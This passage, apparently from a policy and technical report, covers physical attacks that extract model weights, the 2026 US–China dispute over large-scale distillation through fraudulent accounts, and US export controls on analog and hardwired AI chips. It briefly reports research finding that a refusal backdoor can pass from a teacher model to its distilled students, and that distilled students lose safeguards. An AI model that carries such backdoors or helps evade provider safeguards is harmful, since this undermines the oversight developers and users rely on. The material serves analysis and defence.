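Sorrentino and colleagues searched the literature from 2014 to June 2026 and found that power analysis has the best experimental support of the physical attacks, mostly from FPGAs and conventional accelerators. For memristors and other in-memory hardware, they found mainly simulations. They say researchers still need to test such attacks on platforms like Intel's Loihi, IBM's TrueNorth and memristor crossbars.

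Goswami, Das and Suri have the best measured result for a spiking network, which they ran on an FPGA. They began with a two-layer network and later used a larger one that classifies pictures of clothing. Its power use revealed the type of neuron, how many neurons were firing, and some information about whether weights were positive or negative, but not the weights' actual values.

SRAM normally loses its contents without power, but Mahmod and Hicks (2024), whose work appears in the same survey, found that its transistors age differently depending on the data they hold. After long enough, the memory's state when it is next switched on can reveal what it used to contain. They demonstrated this on several ordinary commercial devices, though not on in-memory AI chips. An in-memory chip may hold the same weights in the same cells for years, so unplugging it may not erase all trace of them.

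The networks in these experiments are tiny. IBM's 64-core chip holds roughly 100 times as many weights as the network in the Trojan study, and Taalas's HC1 holds nearly 200,000 times as many, in a different kind of circuit. These results don't show whether extraction would work on a model of that size, how long it would take, or how accurate the copy would be.

These experiments contradict the claim that a model's weights are safe because they are inside a chip. To support that claim, a company would need measurements from finished chips, made by people who know the design and are trying to break it. Until it has them, controlling access to the chips is the more dependable protection. A developer that keeps its chips in a guarded building and serves customers only over the network prevents them from taking the bench measurements that most of these attacks need. A company that sells the chips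 in cars or drones can't do that, and has to rely on circuit defences that researchers have so far tested mostly in simulation.

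## What can be copied without the weights, and the distillation dispute of 2026

A developer that serves its model only over the network keeps customers away from the chips but still sends them the model's answers. A competitor can collect those answers and train another model on them, which is called distillation. Because the competitor never needs the original weights, this works equally well whether they are in a GPU's memory, an analog array or the metal layers of an HC1. Distillation is also the only way one of Hinton's mortal devices could pass on what it had learned.

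In distillation, a student model learns from a stronger teacher model. The student's developer sends the teacher a list of questions, keeps the good answers, and trains the student to predict them token by token. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Once the teacher has answered a hard question, the student's developer can reuse the answer indefinitely.

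Distillation is legal, and AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about competitors who do it without permission. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict how their models' output can be used to build rival models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to its Claude models in China.

### The accusations and the reply

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to a US congressional committee accusing the Chinese company DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American work. According to Taipei Times (2026), the memo also described new, disguised ways to get around OpenAI's defences. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba Of Large-Scale AI Theft* reported that Anthropic added Alibaba to its accusations in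 a June letter to US lawmakers.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, use of computers |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | Agents, software engineering, long tasks |

Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, evidence from other companies. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the Washington think tank SCSP, treats the counts as one company's allegations.

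On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. It says that they extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the "core" of their development strategy.

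China's Commerce Ministry answered the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Chinese officials had already defended distillation as standard practice at talks in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the Chinese officials were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

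### How much of China's progress does it explain?

The same official said Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy. Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined, so distillation would make up only part of that difference.

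How much distillation helps also depends on the training that follows it. The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, describes copied answers as a way to start a model off in a new domain. Developers then need a long period of reinforcement learning, in which the model improves by trial and error. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as this later training grows. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, also thinks losing access to American models wouldn't slow Chinese companies much.

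Some details in the advisory are hard to reconcile with the timing of model releases. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, so the last two could have contributed only to later versions of DeepSeek's models. The advisory also says that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks the timing makes any influence unlikely. The agencies may have information that Lambert doesn't.

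Public evidence supports the claim that Chinese companies collected answers on a large scale and saved money by doing so, but it doesn't establish that this was the main reason for their progress. Benchmark scores can't settle the question because they don't separate a company's own advances from what it copied, as SCSP acknowledges.

### What a student learns and what it misses

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen models, and Epoch AI compares their scores. R1 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token.

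| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32 billion weights | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7 billion weights | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5 billion weights | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-weight student, which would fit on a single HC1, nearly matches R1 on the easier mathematics but falls far behind on the harder tests.

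Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, used invented facts to test skills and knowledge separately. Each fact was a table that matched pairs of digits with randomly chosen digits, so a student couldn't deduce an entry it had never learned. Some teachers knew five tables that the student didn't, while others could combine familiar tables in branching calculations that the student couldn't do. After distillation, students solved 79% of branching calculations with unfamiliar structures, compared with less than 1% when the teacher lacked the skill. Students correctly answered only 13% of simple questions about the new tables.

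The cause was the formula that compares the two models. If *s* is the student's probability for a token and *t* is the teacher's, training minimised the sum, over all possible tokens, of

s × log(s / t)

A correct answer barely counts if the student gives it a tiny probability *s*. Tang and Yang then swapped *s* and *t* and minimised the sum of *t* × log(*t* / *s*), which gives that answer a large weight, and students learned the facts much better. Both formulas need the teacher's probabilities, which a text-only service doesn't provide. But training on written answers resembles the swapped version, because the teacher's most probable tokens appear most often in its text. Ordinary distillation from text may therefore pass on facts better than the 13% suggests.

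Students can also learn things nobody meant to teach them. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026), a teacher had trained on questions from the GPQA science test, and its students improved on that test even when they learned only from number sequences the teacher had written. A backdoor, a hidden trigger that made the teacher refuse requests, transferred weakly through the teacher's text and much more strongly through its probabilities. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) found that students gained general ability but did not inherit most of the examples that only the teacher had memorised.

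A student model can match its teacher's test scores and still lose other abilities. Wang (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, collects cases in which students kept a teacher's accuracy but lost its ability to estimate when it might be wrong, resist attacks or refuse the right requests. One study of distilled code models found that up to 62% of their behaviour differed from the teacher's in ways that accuracy scores had missed. *Probing to Refine* (2026) gives a simpler example of a student that can solve 5 − 2 = 3 but fails on 3 + 2 = 5.

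Copying a skill doesn't always require training. *D-Skill* (Yuan, Li and Gonzalez, 2026) has a teacher model and a student model attempt the same tasks, compares their attempts, and writes lessons from the differences for the student to read before starting work. This closed 75–95% of the performance gap between the two models on spreadsheet tasks, simulated household tasks and chess puzzles. Because the student's weights don't change, even a model hardwired into a chip could benefit from such lessons, if it could follow them.

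### A remote service or a sealed chip

To stop distillation, a company has to detect it. A single question about data analysis looks innocent, but Anthropic can see when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it, because every question passes through its servers. Someone who runs a sealed chip or appliance on their own premises can ask the same questions without the maker seeing any of them.

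| | Remote service | Sealed chip on the customer's premises |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks, and what | The provider can log both | The maker sees neither, unless the chip reports back |
| Limits on use | The provider can change them at any time | The maker has to build them in |
| Suspected distillation | The provider can alter answers or close accounts | The maker has no means to respond |
| Physical access to the chip | Customers have none | The customer can take measurements on a bench |
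| Customer's own data | It passes through the provider | It can stay on the premises |

The agencies recommend detecting suspicious use, subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, and sharing information between companies. All three measures depend on seeing customers' requests.

This supervision is unreliable. Anthropic describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with ordinary customers' requests. When Anthropic closes an account, a new one replaces it. In Senate testimony, Helen Toner (2026) said American companies have had "mixed success" in detecting and preventing misuse, partly because strict checks also make their products harder to use. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before the resulting model came out, but MiniMax had already sent millions of requests.

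A sealed chip would make collection easier, especially if it were fast. Epoch AI estimates that distilling R1 requires around 4 billion tokens of text. At the HC1's 17,000 tokens per second, one card could generate that much in less than three days, although a model as large as R1 would need many chips. A built-in limit of 50 tokens per second would raise this to two and a half years, but a buyer with 100 such appliances would need only nine days. The limit would also remove the speed that Taalas is selling.

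Makers could keep some control without reading customers' questions. An appliance could stop after a fixed number of tokens until the maker renewed its licence, which would reveal heavy use but not what the customer asked. It could also add a watermark, a statistical pattern in its text that might later show up in a student model trained on that text. *DistillGuard* (2026) notes that watermarks detect distillation rather than prevent it, so they would help mainly in a legal dispute.

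The maker would also have to decide what leaves the sealed part. Lambert says answers are very hard to train on without the reasoning that led to them. A remote provider can withhold the reasoning and send only the answer. An appliance would have to remove the reasoning inside the sealed part, and should keep its token probabilities there too.

A remote service is the better choice for a model whose abilities a competitor would pay to copy, and the developer can run it on hardwired or analog chips in its own building. A sealed appliance suits a hospital that can't send patient records elsewhere, provided the maker could accept having the model imitated.

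### What the seal still protects

Defenders of sealed hardware can fairly reply that distillation usually produces a weaker model than the original. Someone with the weight file has all of the model's abilities, including those nobody thought to ask about. A distiller also needs a capable model to start from, as well as computing power and time for training, and has to collect new answers when the original's developer releases a better version.

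Someone with the weight file can also easily fine-tune the model on new material, remove its refusals, or examine how it works inside. The buyer of a sealed chip can do none of this unless the chip accepts adapters or the buyer extracts the weights. Even a remote service can expose some of its model's weights. *DistillGuard* cites researchers who in 2024 recovered one layer of a commercial language model through its public interface.

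But the student is an ordinary file, and its owner can fine-tune it freely. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Sealing the weights in the chip therefore protects that model's safeguards, but can't ensure that a weaker imitation has any.

The reply is most convincing for models that a developer hasn't released. Outsiders can't distil a model they can't query, so stealing the weights is the direct way to obtain it. Once a model is on public sale, sealing its weights protects only the capabilities that the best imitation fails to reproduce.

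### The know-how behind the model

A competitor may gain more from learning how a developer trains its models than from any one model. In a 2026 RAND report, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the term "algorithmic insights" for the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a competitor who obtained two years' worth of insights could train an equally good model with an eighth of the computing power.

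Insights are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories. A useful idea can be short enough for an employee to let slip in conversation at a conference. The report lists 44 ways to obtain insights, and the experts RAND consulted rated human routes as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to leading states.

RAND defines five security levels for insights, in addition to its levels for weights. The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the knowledge they need. The highest levels could require isolated workplaces, government-style vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel. These measures would probably disrupt daily work more than guarding a weight file does, because researchers need to talk to one another.

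No chip can fully protect this know-how. Sealing the weights helps, because weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them. But a developer that wants a hardwired chip has to explain the model's architecture to the chip's designers, so another company learns part of the know-how.

Competitors can also work out methods themselves once they know a result is possible. Epoch AI says a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, using limited public information. Several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1.

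## US export controls on chips and on weights

Governments can control chips more easily than know-how because a chip has to cross a border physically. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls chip exports through a list of numbered entries, each describing a type of product and the destinations for which exporters need a licence. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for physical goods. D stands for software and E for technology in other entries.

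An exporter first classifies the product by finding the entry that fits it, then checks whether exporting it to the destination requires a licence. AI chips are classified mostly by computing power, so whether an unusual chip needs a licence depends on how BIS counts that power.

### Analog and spiking chips in the 2022 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced export control entry 3A090 in October 2022 to limit China's access to chips for AI and supercomputers. Under its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the entry covered only chips that could exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of computing power.

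For digital chips, the score was TOPS multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that did 600 TOPS at 8 bits scored 4,800, as did one that did 300 TOPS at 16 bits. Analog operations have no bit length, so BIS multiplied their TOPS by a fixed 8. An analog chip therefore reached the threshold at

4,800 ÷ 8 = 600 TOPS

Some summaries give the figure as 38,400 TOPS. That comes from multiplying 4,800 by 8 instead of dividing, and it is 64 times too high.

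If a chip had analog and digital parts, the exporter added their scores. For example, a chip with 400 analog TOPS (a score of 3,200) and 200 digital TOPS at 8 bits (1,600) scored 4,800 in total.

BIS applied the term "primitive computational units" to ordinary digital multipliers and other listed technologies, including memristors, analog nonvolatile weights, light-based processors and spiking units. Such a unit takes one or more inputs, produces one or more outputs and contains "zero or more modifiable weights". Because a unit did not need modifiable weights, the definition also covered circuits with fixed weights.

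The rule included a formula for counting the operations of these units. Whenever a unit updated an output using N inputs, it performed 2N − 1 operations, and each modifiable weight counted as an extra input. For one crossbar column with 256 inputs, this gives

- modifiable weights: N = 256 + 256 = 512, so 2 × 512 − 1 = 1,023 operations
- fixed weights: N = 256, so 2 × 256 − 1 = 511 operations

In both cases, the column performs 256 multiplications and 255 additions, or 511 operations. The formula therefore gave an accurate count for fixed weights and roughly twice the true count for modifiable ones. One possible justification is that a chip with modifiable weights can run any model that fits, whereas a hardwired chip can run only one.

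IBM's 64-core analog chip was well below the threshold of 4,800. Its advertised peak of 63.1 TOPS gives a score of 505. If IBM followed the industry's habit of counting each multiplication and addition as two operations, the 2N − 1 formula would double the score to about 1,010, a fifth of the threshold.

BIS also told exporters to assume the highest TOPS figure the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure, and a brochure's figure might not be based on the 2N − 1 formula. Companies complained that the industry had no consistent definition of an "operation".

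### Why the bandwidth test suited GPUs

The 600-gigabyte test applied to links between chips and excluded traffic to volatile memory, such as the memory from which a GPU fetches its weights. Fast links matter for training a large model because thousands of GPUs have to keep exchanging results.

A chip that holds its own weights and only runs a finished model can work with much slower links. If it contains the whole model, little more than text needs to enter and leave. If the model is spread over several hardwired chips, and each chip sends the next a list of 4,096 two-byte numbers for every token, then at 17,000 tokens per second each link carries about 0.14 gigabytes per second. Serving many users at once would increase this traffic, but it would have to grow more than 4,000-fold to reach the threshold of 600 gigabytes per second.

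The 2022 rule named analog and in-memory chips, but its bandwidth test would have exempted many of them no matter how fast they computed. Exempting them was reasonable if the aim was to limit training, but less so if BIS also cared about who could run a powerful model.

### Total processing performance

BIS rewrote the entry a year later. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) had learned that some chips outside it offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. The new version has no bandwidth test and measures total processing performance (TPP):

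TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. A chip with 300 MacTOPS at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800.

BIS added a second measure, performance density, to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. It is a chip's TPP divided by the area, in square millimetres, of its logic made with three-dimensional transistors.

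| Part of the entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. BIS also extended the licence requirement beyond China to several dozen other countries, because Chinese buyers had been getting chips through third countries and foreign subsidiaries.

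Whether Taalas's HC1 falls under 3A090.b depends on the bit length of its inputs, a detail that a manufacturer may not publish. The weights have only 3 or 6 bits, but TPP is calculated from the longer bit length, which is that of the inputs. Generating 17,000 tokens per second with 8 billion weights takes about 136 trillion multiply-accumulates per second. With 8-bit inputs, the TPP would be 2 × 136 × 8 = 2,176, and dividing by the chip's 815 square millimetres gives a density of 2.7, just outside 3A090.b. With 16-bit inputs, the TPP would be 4,352 and the density 5.3, which would put the chip in 3A090.b.

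Even these are minimum figures. The 17,000 tokens are for a single user, whose tokens have to pass through the model's layers one after another. TPP depends on the theoretical peak, when every layer is busy, which could be far higher, so only someone who knows the HC1's design can classify it.

Hardwired chips also make it harder to say what counts as a multiplication. In the design by Liu and colleagues, the chip adds up the inputs to each output in groups, so each output needs 16 multiplications instead of 2,880. Counting only the multiplications the chip performs would make the TPP 180 times smaller than counting the equivalent work. Counting the equivalent work fits the purpose of the control better, and BIS says it based the formula on how manufacturers report performance in datasheets. But the technical notes don't address such a design, and the choice is up to BIS, not the exporter.

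### Does the rule still cover analog arithmetic?

The 2023 version of the rule applies to chips with "one or more digital processing units". The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) deleted the multiplier of 8, the paragraph on analog units, and the list that named memristors and spiking units. It is unclear whether analog arithmetic still counts towards a chip's total processing performance (TPP).

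The word "digital" is the main reason to think 3A090 doesn't cover analog chips. In 2022 BIS wrote separate paragraphs for digital and analog units, but a year later it kept only the word "digital". The TPP formula also needs a bit length, and BIS gave no way to assign one to an analog weight. BIS used broader wording in a note to 4A090, the entry for computers that contain restricted chips. The note explicitly includes analog computers, though such a computer still has to contain a chip that meets 3A090.a.

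There are also good arguments that the entry covers analog chips. Nearly all of them also contain digital circuits, and BIS defines TPP as a total over "all processing units on the integrated circuit". The TPP of a chip with one digital unit might therefore have to include its analog arrays. BIS still lists "in-memory processors" among the chips that the entry covers, but this isn't conclusive because some in-memory chips are fully digital. BIS also described the rewrite as a simplification that would "expand the scope of control", which suggests that it didn't intend to release a whole class of chips.

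However, BIS's explanations don't always match the text of its rules. In reply to one comment, it wrote that it had kept the bandwidth measure in 3A090, but the entry printed in the same document has no bandwidth measure.

The uncertainty extends to spiking chips. If an input is a single pulse, the chip can add the weight to a running total without multiplying. This could be treated as multiplication by 1, with the weight supplying the bit length, or as no multiply-accumulate at all. The 2022 formula avoided the problem because it counted inputs instead of multiplications.

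The case for coverage is stronger for a chip that combines analog arrays with substantial digital processors than for one that is almost entirely analog. An exporter of either chip can ask BIS for an official classification and, until it gets one, is safest assuming that the analog part counts. It should also check the wording in force on the day of shipment, since BIS has amended the entry several times. For instance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) corrected its licence table in February 2025. BIS's summary of its latest changes, from November 2026, doesn't mention analog arithmetic.

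The answer affects few existing analog chips. IBM's 64-core chip would have a TPP of about 505 at 8 bits, less than a third of the lowest threshold of 1,600. EnCharge's EN100, at just over 200 TOPS, would reach that threshold at 8 bits, but the entry excludes chips with that TPP unless the maker designs or markets them for data centres.

A chip outside 3A090 may still fall under another entry on the list, 3A991.p, which covers other chips that do 8 TOPS or more and doesn't contain the word "digital". IBM's chip would fit there, but the entry by itself requires a licence only for a few destinations, such as Iran and North Korea.

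### Older entries for neural computers and circuits

The list also has a much older entry, 4A004, which covers "neural computers" and has no performance threshold. BIS defines them as devices that mimic neurons and have the "hardware capability to modulate the weights and numbers of the interconnections" based on "previous data".

A hardwired chip doesn't fit this definition, because its weights can't change. A GPU can change a model's weights, but it does so through software. IBM's analog chips can change their weights in hardware, but the new values come from a file, and the definition's phrase "based on previous data" more naturally describes learning. Chips that learn in place, such as Intel's Loihi 2 and the memristor array that learned to tell bears apart, fit best.

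Entry 4A004, which is old and rarely discussed, may therefore cover small learning chips that 3A090 would not, and it requires a licence for national security reasons. It also lists optical computers, but only those whose logic consists of directly coupled optical devices. A neural computer that also reaches the performance limits for AI chips falls under a stricter paragraph, 4A004.z.

The general entry for integrated circuits also has a line for neural network circuits, 3A001.a.9, which has no threshold or definition. Read literally, it could cover the AI circuits in an ordinary phone. BIS is unlikely to intend that, since the thresholds and exemptions in 3A090 would then have little purpose. The line probably has a narrower meaning, but it may still cover a chip that resembles a physical neural network.

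The know-how for making such circuits has its own entry, 3E001. A note to that entry exempts know-how for circuits on this part of the list if they use a process of 130 nanometres or larger and have no more than three metal layers. The exemption would cover know-how for some simple laboratory devices, but not for IBM's 14-nanometre chips.

### The control on weights that never took effect

In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS put the weights of advanced models on the control list for the first time. It did so through the AI Diffusion Rule, which also set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips. The new entry, 4E091, covered the weights of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, unless their developers had published them.

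Training is commonly estimated to take six operations per weight per token. A model with a trillion weights, trained on 20 trillion tokens, would need 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 2 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, just over the limit. The Llama model in the HC1 would have been exempt however many operations its training took, because Meta had published its weights.

Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule and until January 2026 to comply with the rest, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. After protests from industry and allied governments, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. It formally withdrew most of the rule on 19 November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that the withdrawal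 removed 4E091, the control on weights. That control had existed for 22 months and was never enforced.

The control list now has no entry specifically for model weights, so it doesn't class models as sensitive based on how much training went into them. BIS can still require a licence to export closed weights, depending on who will receive them or what they will be used for, such as weapons of mass destruction.

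Under a future control, officials could test a chip's speed but could not tell from the chip how many operations it took to train the model inside, a practical problem that never arose under 4E091. The exporter would have to supply training records, and BIS would have to decide whether to believe them. BIS would also have to decide whether a version with fewer bits per weight, like the one in the HC1, counts as the same model.

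### A chip that contains a model

The chip entries don't mention any model that a chip might contain, and 4E091 covered weights as technology, not as part of a product. BIS could treat a hardwired chip as goods, as weights or as both.

At present, a chip with a model's weights built in would be classified as goods. The exporter would calculate its total processing performance (TPP) and performance density, and the model inside would not affect the classification. A chip made abroad can also fall under US law if its production relied on certain American technology, software or equipment. This matters for the HC1, which is made in Taiwan and was designed by a company that was Canadian until AMD bought it.

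The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) already classifies some products by what they contain. Under 4A090, a computer needs a licence if it contains a restricted chip. One company objected that a single chip could bring a whole civilian product under control. BIS replied that adding the chip changes the product's technical characteristics. The same reasoning could apply to a chip that contains a powerful model.

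Another precedent covers products that fit two entries. An encryption device with a fast AI chip stays in the encryption entry, but since 2023 it has had its own paragraph there, marked with a z, with the stricter licence rules for AI. BIS could write a similar paragraph for chips that contain restricted weights, though an inspector would find weights in a metal layer harder to identify than a chip inside a computer, because they have no label like the chip's part number.

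If BIS did restrict weights again, the date on which they left the country would depend on the kind of chip.

| Chip | What crosses the border | When the weights leave |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | A chip without a model | Only if someone also sends the file |
| Hardwired chip made abroad | Layout data, later the finished cards | When the designer sends the layout data to the foundry |
| Analog chip programmed at home | A chip with a model in it | With each chip |
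| Analog chip programmed abroad | A blank chip and a file | When the owner sends the file |
| Chip that learns in place | A blank chip | Never, because the weights form abroad |

For a hardwired model, the first export would therefore happen before any chip existed. A developer that kept every finished card in its own American data centre might still need a licence to have them made in Taiwan. Masks and part-finished wafers raise the same question. BIS applies its normal chip limits to an unfinished wafer once "the function has been determined". A Taalas wafer without its two custom layers already has its transistors and most of its wiring, but nothing on it yet determines which model it will run.

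A company could lawfully export a blank chip that learns in place, and the buyer could then train it to do something BIS would never have licensed. The same is true of GPUs, which is why BIS restricts their export according to computing power. Today's learning chips are too small for this to matter much.

### Are weights easier to control inside a chip?

Weights built into a chip are more like the goods that export officials know how to control. A card has a serial number and a shipping address, and a licence can specify how many cards go to which buyer, whereas a file can cross a border in minutes and leave no trace at customs. The number of cards also limits how much the buyer can use the model. If an American company sells 100 HC1 cards abroad, the buyer can generate up to 1.7 million tokens per second, while exporting the file would set no such limit.

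The buyer also can't easily alter the model. If BIS were willing to let a foreign hospital use a closed model but not own its weights, a hardwired card would be a reasonable compromise.

However, a diverted hardwired card gives its holder a working model, which a smuggled GPU does not, and neither the developer nor BIS can withdraw that model. The holder could also try to extract the weights or distil the model.

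TPP is also a poor measure of what such a card can do. Running a model with 100 billion weights at 50 tokens per second, fast enough for one person, takes about 10 TOPS. At 8 bits that is a TPP of 80, a twentieth of the lowest threshold in 3A090. The thresholds make sense for general-purpose chips, where more computing power means more training, but they don't measure whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon. To control that, Congress or BIS would need a test based on the model as well as the chip.

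Exporting a model hardwired into a chip allows more control than sending the customer a file of weights, but less than keeping the weights at home and selling access over the internet. Most leading American developers serve their best models over the internet, so for them hardwired exports would probably mean less control.

### China sales and the burden on foundries

From 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security reviewed most applications to export restricted AI chips to China with a presumption of denial. In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* changed this to case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. An H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of roughly 15,800, more than three times the main threshold.

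One condition of the relaxed policy is that the chip was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule in mid-January. Taalas unveiled the HC1 in February, and EnCharge still had no general release date for its chip in November. If BIS decided that either chip belonged in 3A090, its maker apparently couldn't rely on the relaxed policy, even though both chips are much less powerful than an H200. The condition is a sensible way to limit the policy to known products, but it favours established designs over new kinds of chip.

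The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also left some exporters unsure which older requirements still applied when it backed away from the AI Diffusion Rule. On 31 May 2026 BIS (2026) clarified that exporters still need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips are going. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* traces this requirement to November 2023, so it has covered chips supplied to a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia since then.

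The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) also requires foundries to presume that certain advanced logic chips fall under 3A090.a and are for data centres, unless they can show otherwise. In November 2026, BIS reduced the number of ways to overcome this presumption, depending on where the chip's designer or its parent company is based.

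The presumption partly resolves the uncertainty about unusual chips. A start-up in an affected country that brings a hardwired design to an advanced foundry can't simply assert that its TPP is low. If the chip holds a secret model, however, showing what the chip does could reveal more about the model to the foundry.

### Remote access

Companies can also use chips without importing them. Commenters on the 2022 rule warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that Chinese companies could rent computing power in other countries, and BIS replied in 2023 that it shared the concern. It then issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

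Exporters now need a licence to supply restricted chips if they know a data centre will use them to give companies from China, Macau or other embargoed countries a significant amount of computing power. Morrison Foerster put the limit at a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Data centres that operate as one system count together, so if such a customer had access to 500 H200s in one building and 300 in another that shares its workload, the total of about 12.7 million would exceed the limit.

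The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after the chips arrive, and its owner or operator may then need the licence. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue the service. BIS will decide applications case by case, and it exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. Many export rules exempt foreign products that contain only a small share of American parts, but the remote-access rule has no such exemption.

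BIS wrote these provisions with rented GPUs in mind, where customers bring their own model or train one. In a data centre full of hardwired chips, customers can't train anything on the chips and can only send questions to a model that someone else chose. This may be a reason to treat such a data centre more leniently. But BIS wants to limit computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and these customers are running one. They could also use its answers to train a model of their own.

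It is unclear whether selling answers from a fixed model counts as giving someone access to computing power, or whether only renting out chips does. If it does count, it is also unclear how much of the chips' combined TPP to attribute to each customer. The limit covers chips that fall under 3A090 and related entries, so the doubts about how to classify analog and hardwired chips apply here too. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and the makers and operators of such chips can ask it to clarify these points.

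## Auditing models on neuromorphic chips

Export officials classify a chip mainly by how fast it computes, whereas an auditor has to find out how the model on it behaves. Kashif and colleagues argue that neuromorphic chips will defeat current auditing methods and the laws that depend on them. They make three claims:

- Laws treat the amount of computation as a sign of a model's abilities and risks. Spiking chips compute only when a pulse arrives, so thresholds such as the 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act don't fit them.
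- Auditors expect fixed weights that they can inspect, but neuromorphic chips change their weights while running.
- Data rules assume that training ends before use begins. A chip that learns from its surroundings never stops training, so nobody can list its training data in advance.

These claims depend on different properties, which don't always occur together. A spiking chip can run fixed weights, and a company can retrain a model on ordinary GPUs every night.

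### What each kind of audit needs from the chip

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, classify audits by what the auditor can see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What this requires |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send inputs and study the outputs | A working chip whose model stays the same during the test |
| White-box | Examine weights and internal signals, calculate which inputs are most likely to cause a failure, fine-tune the model | The weights, and hardware that can run these analyses |
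| Outside-the-box | Study the training data, methods, source code and the developer's own tests | Good records, but nothing from the chip |

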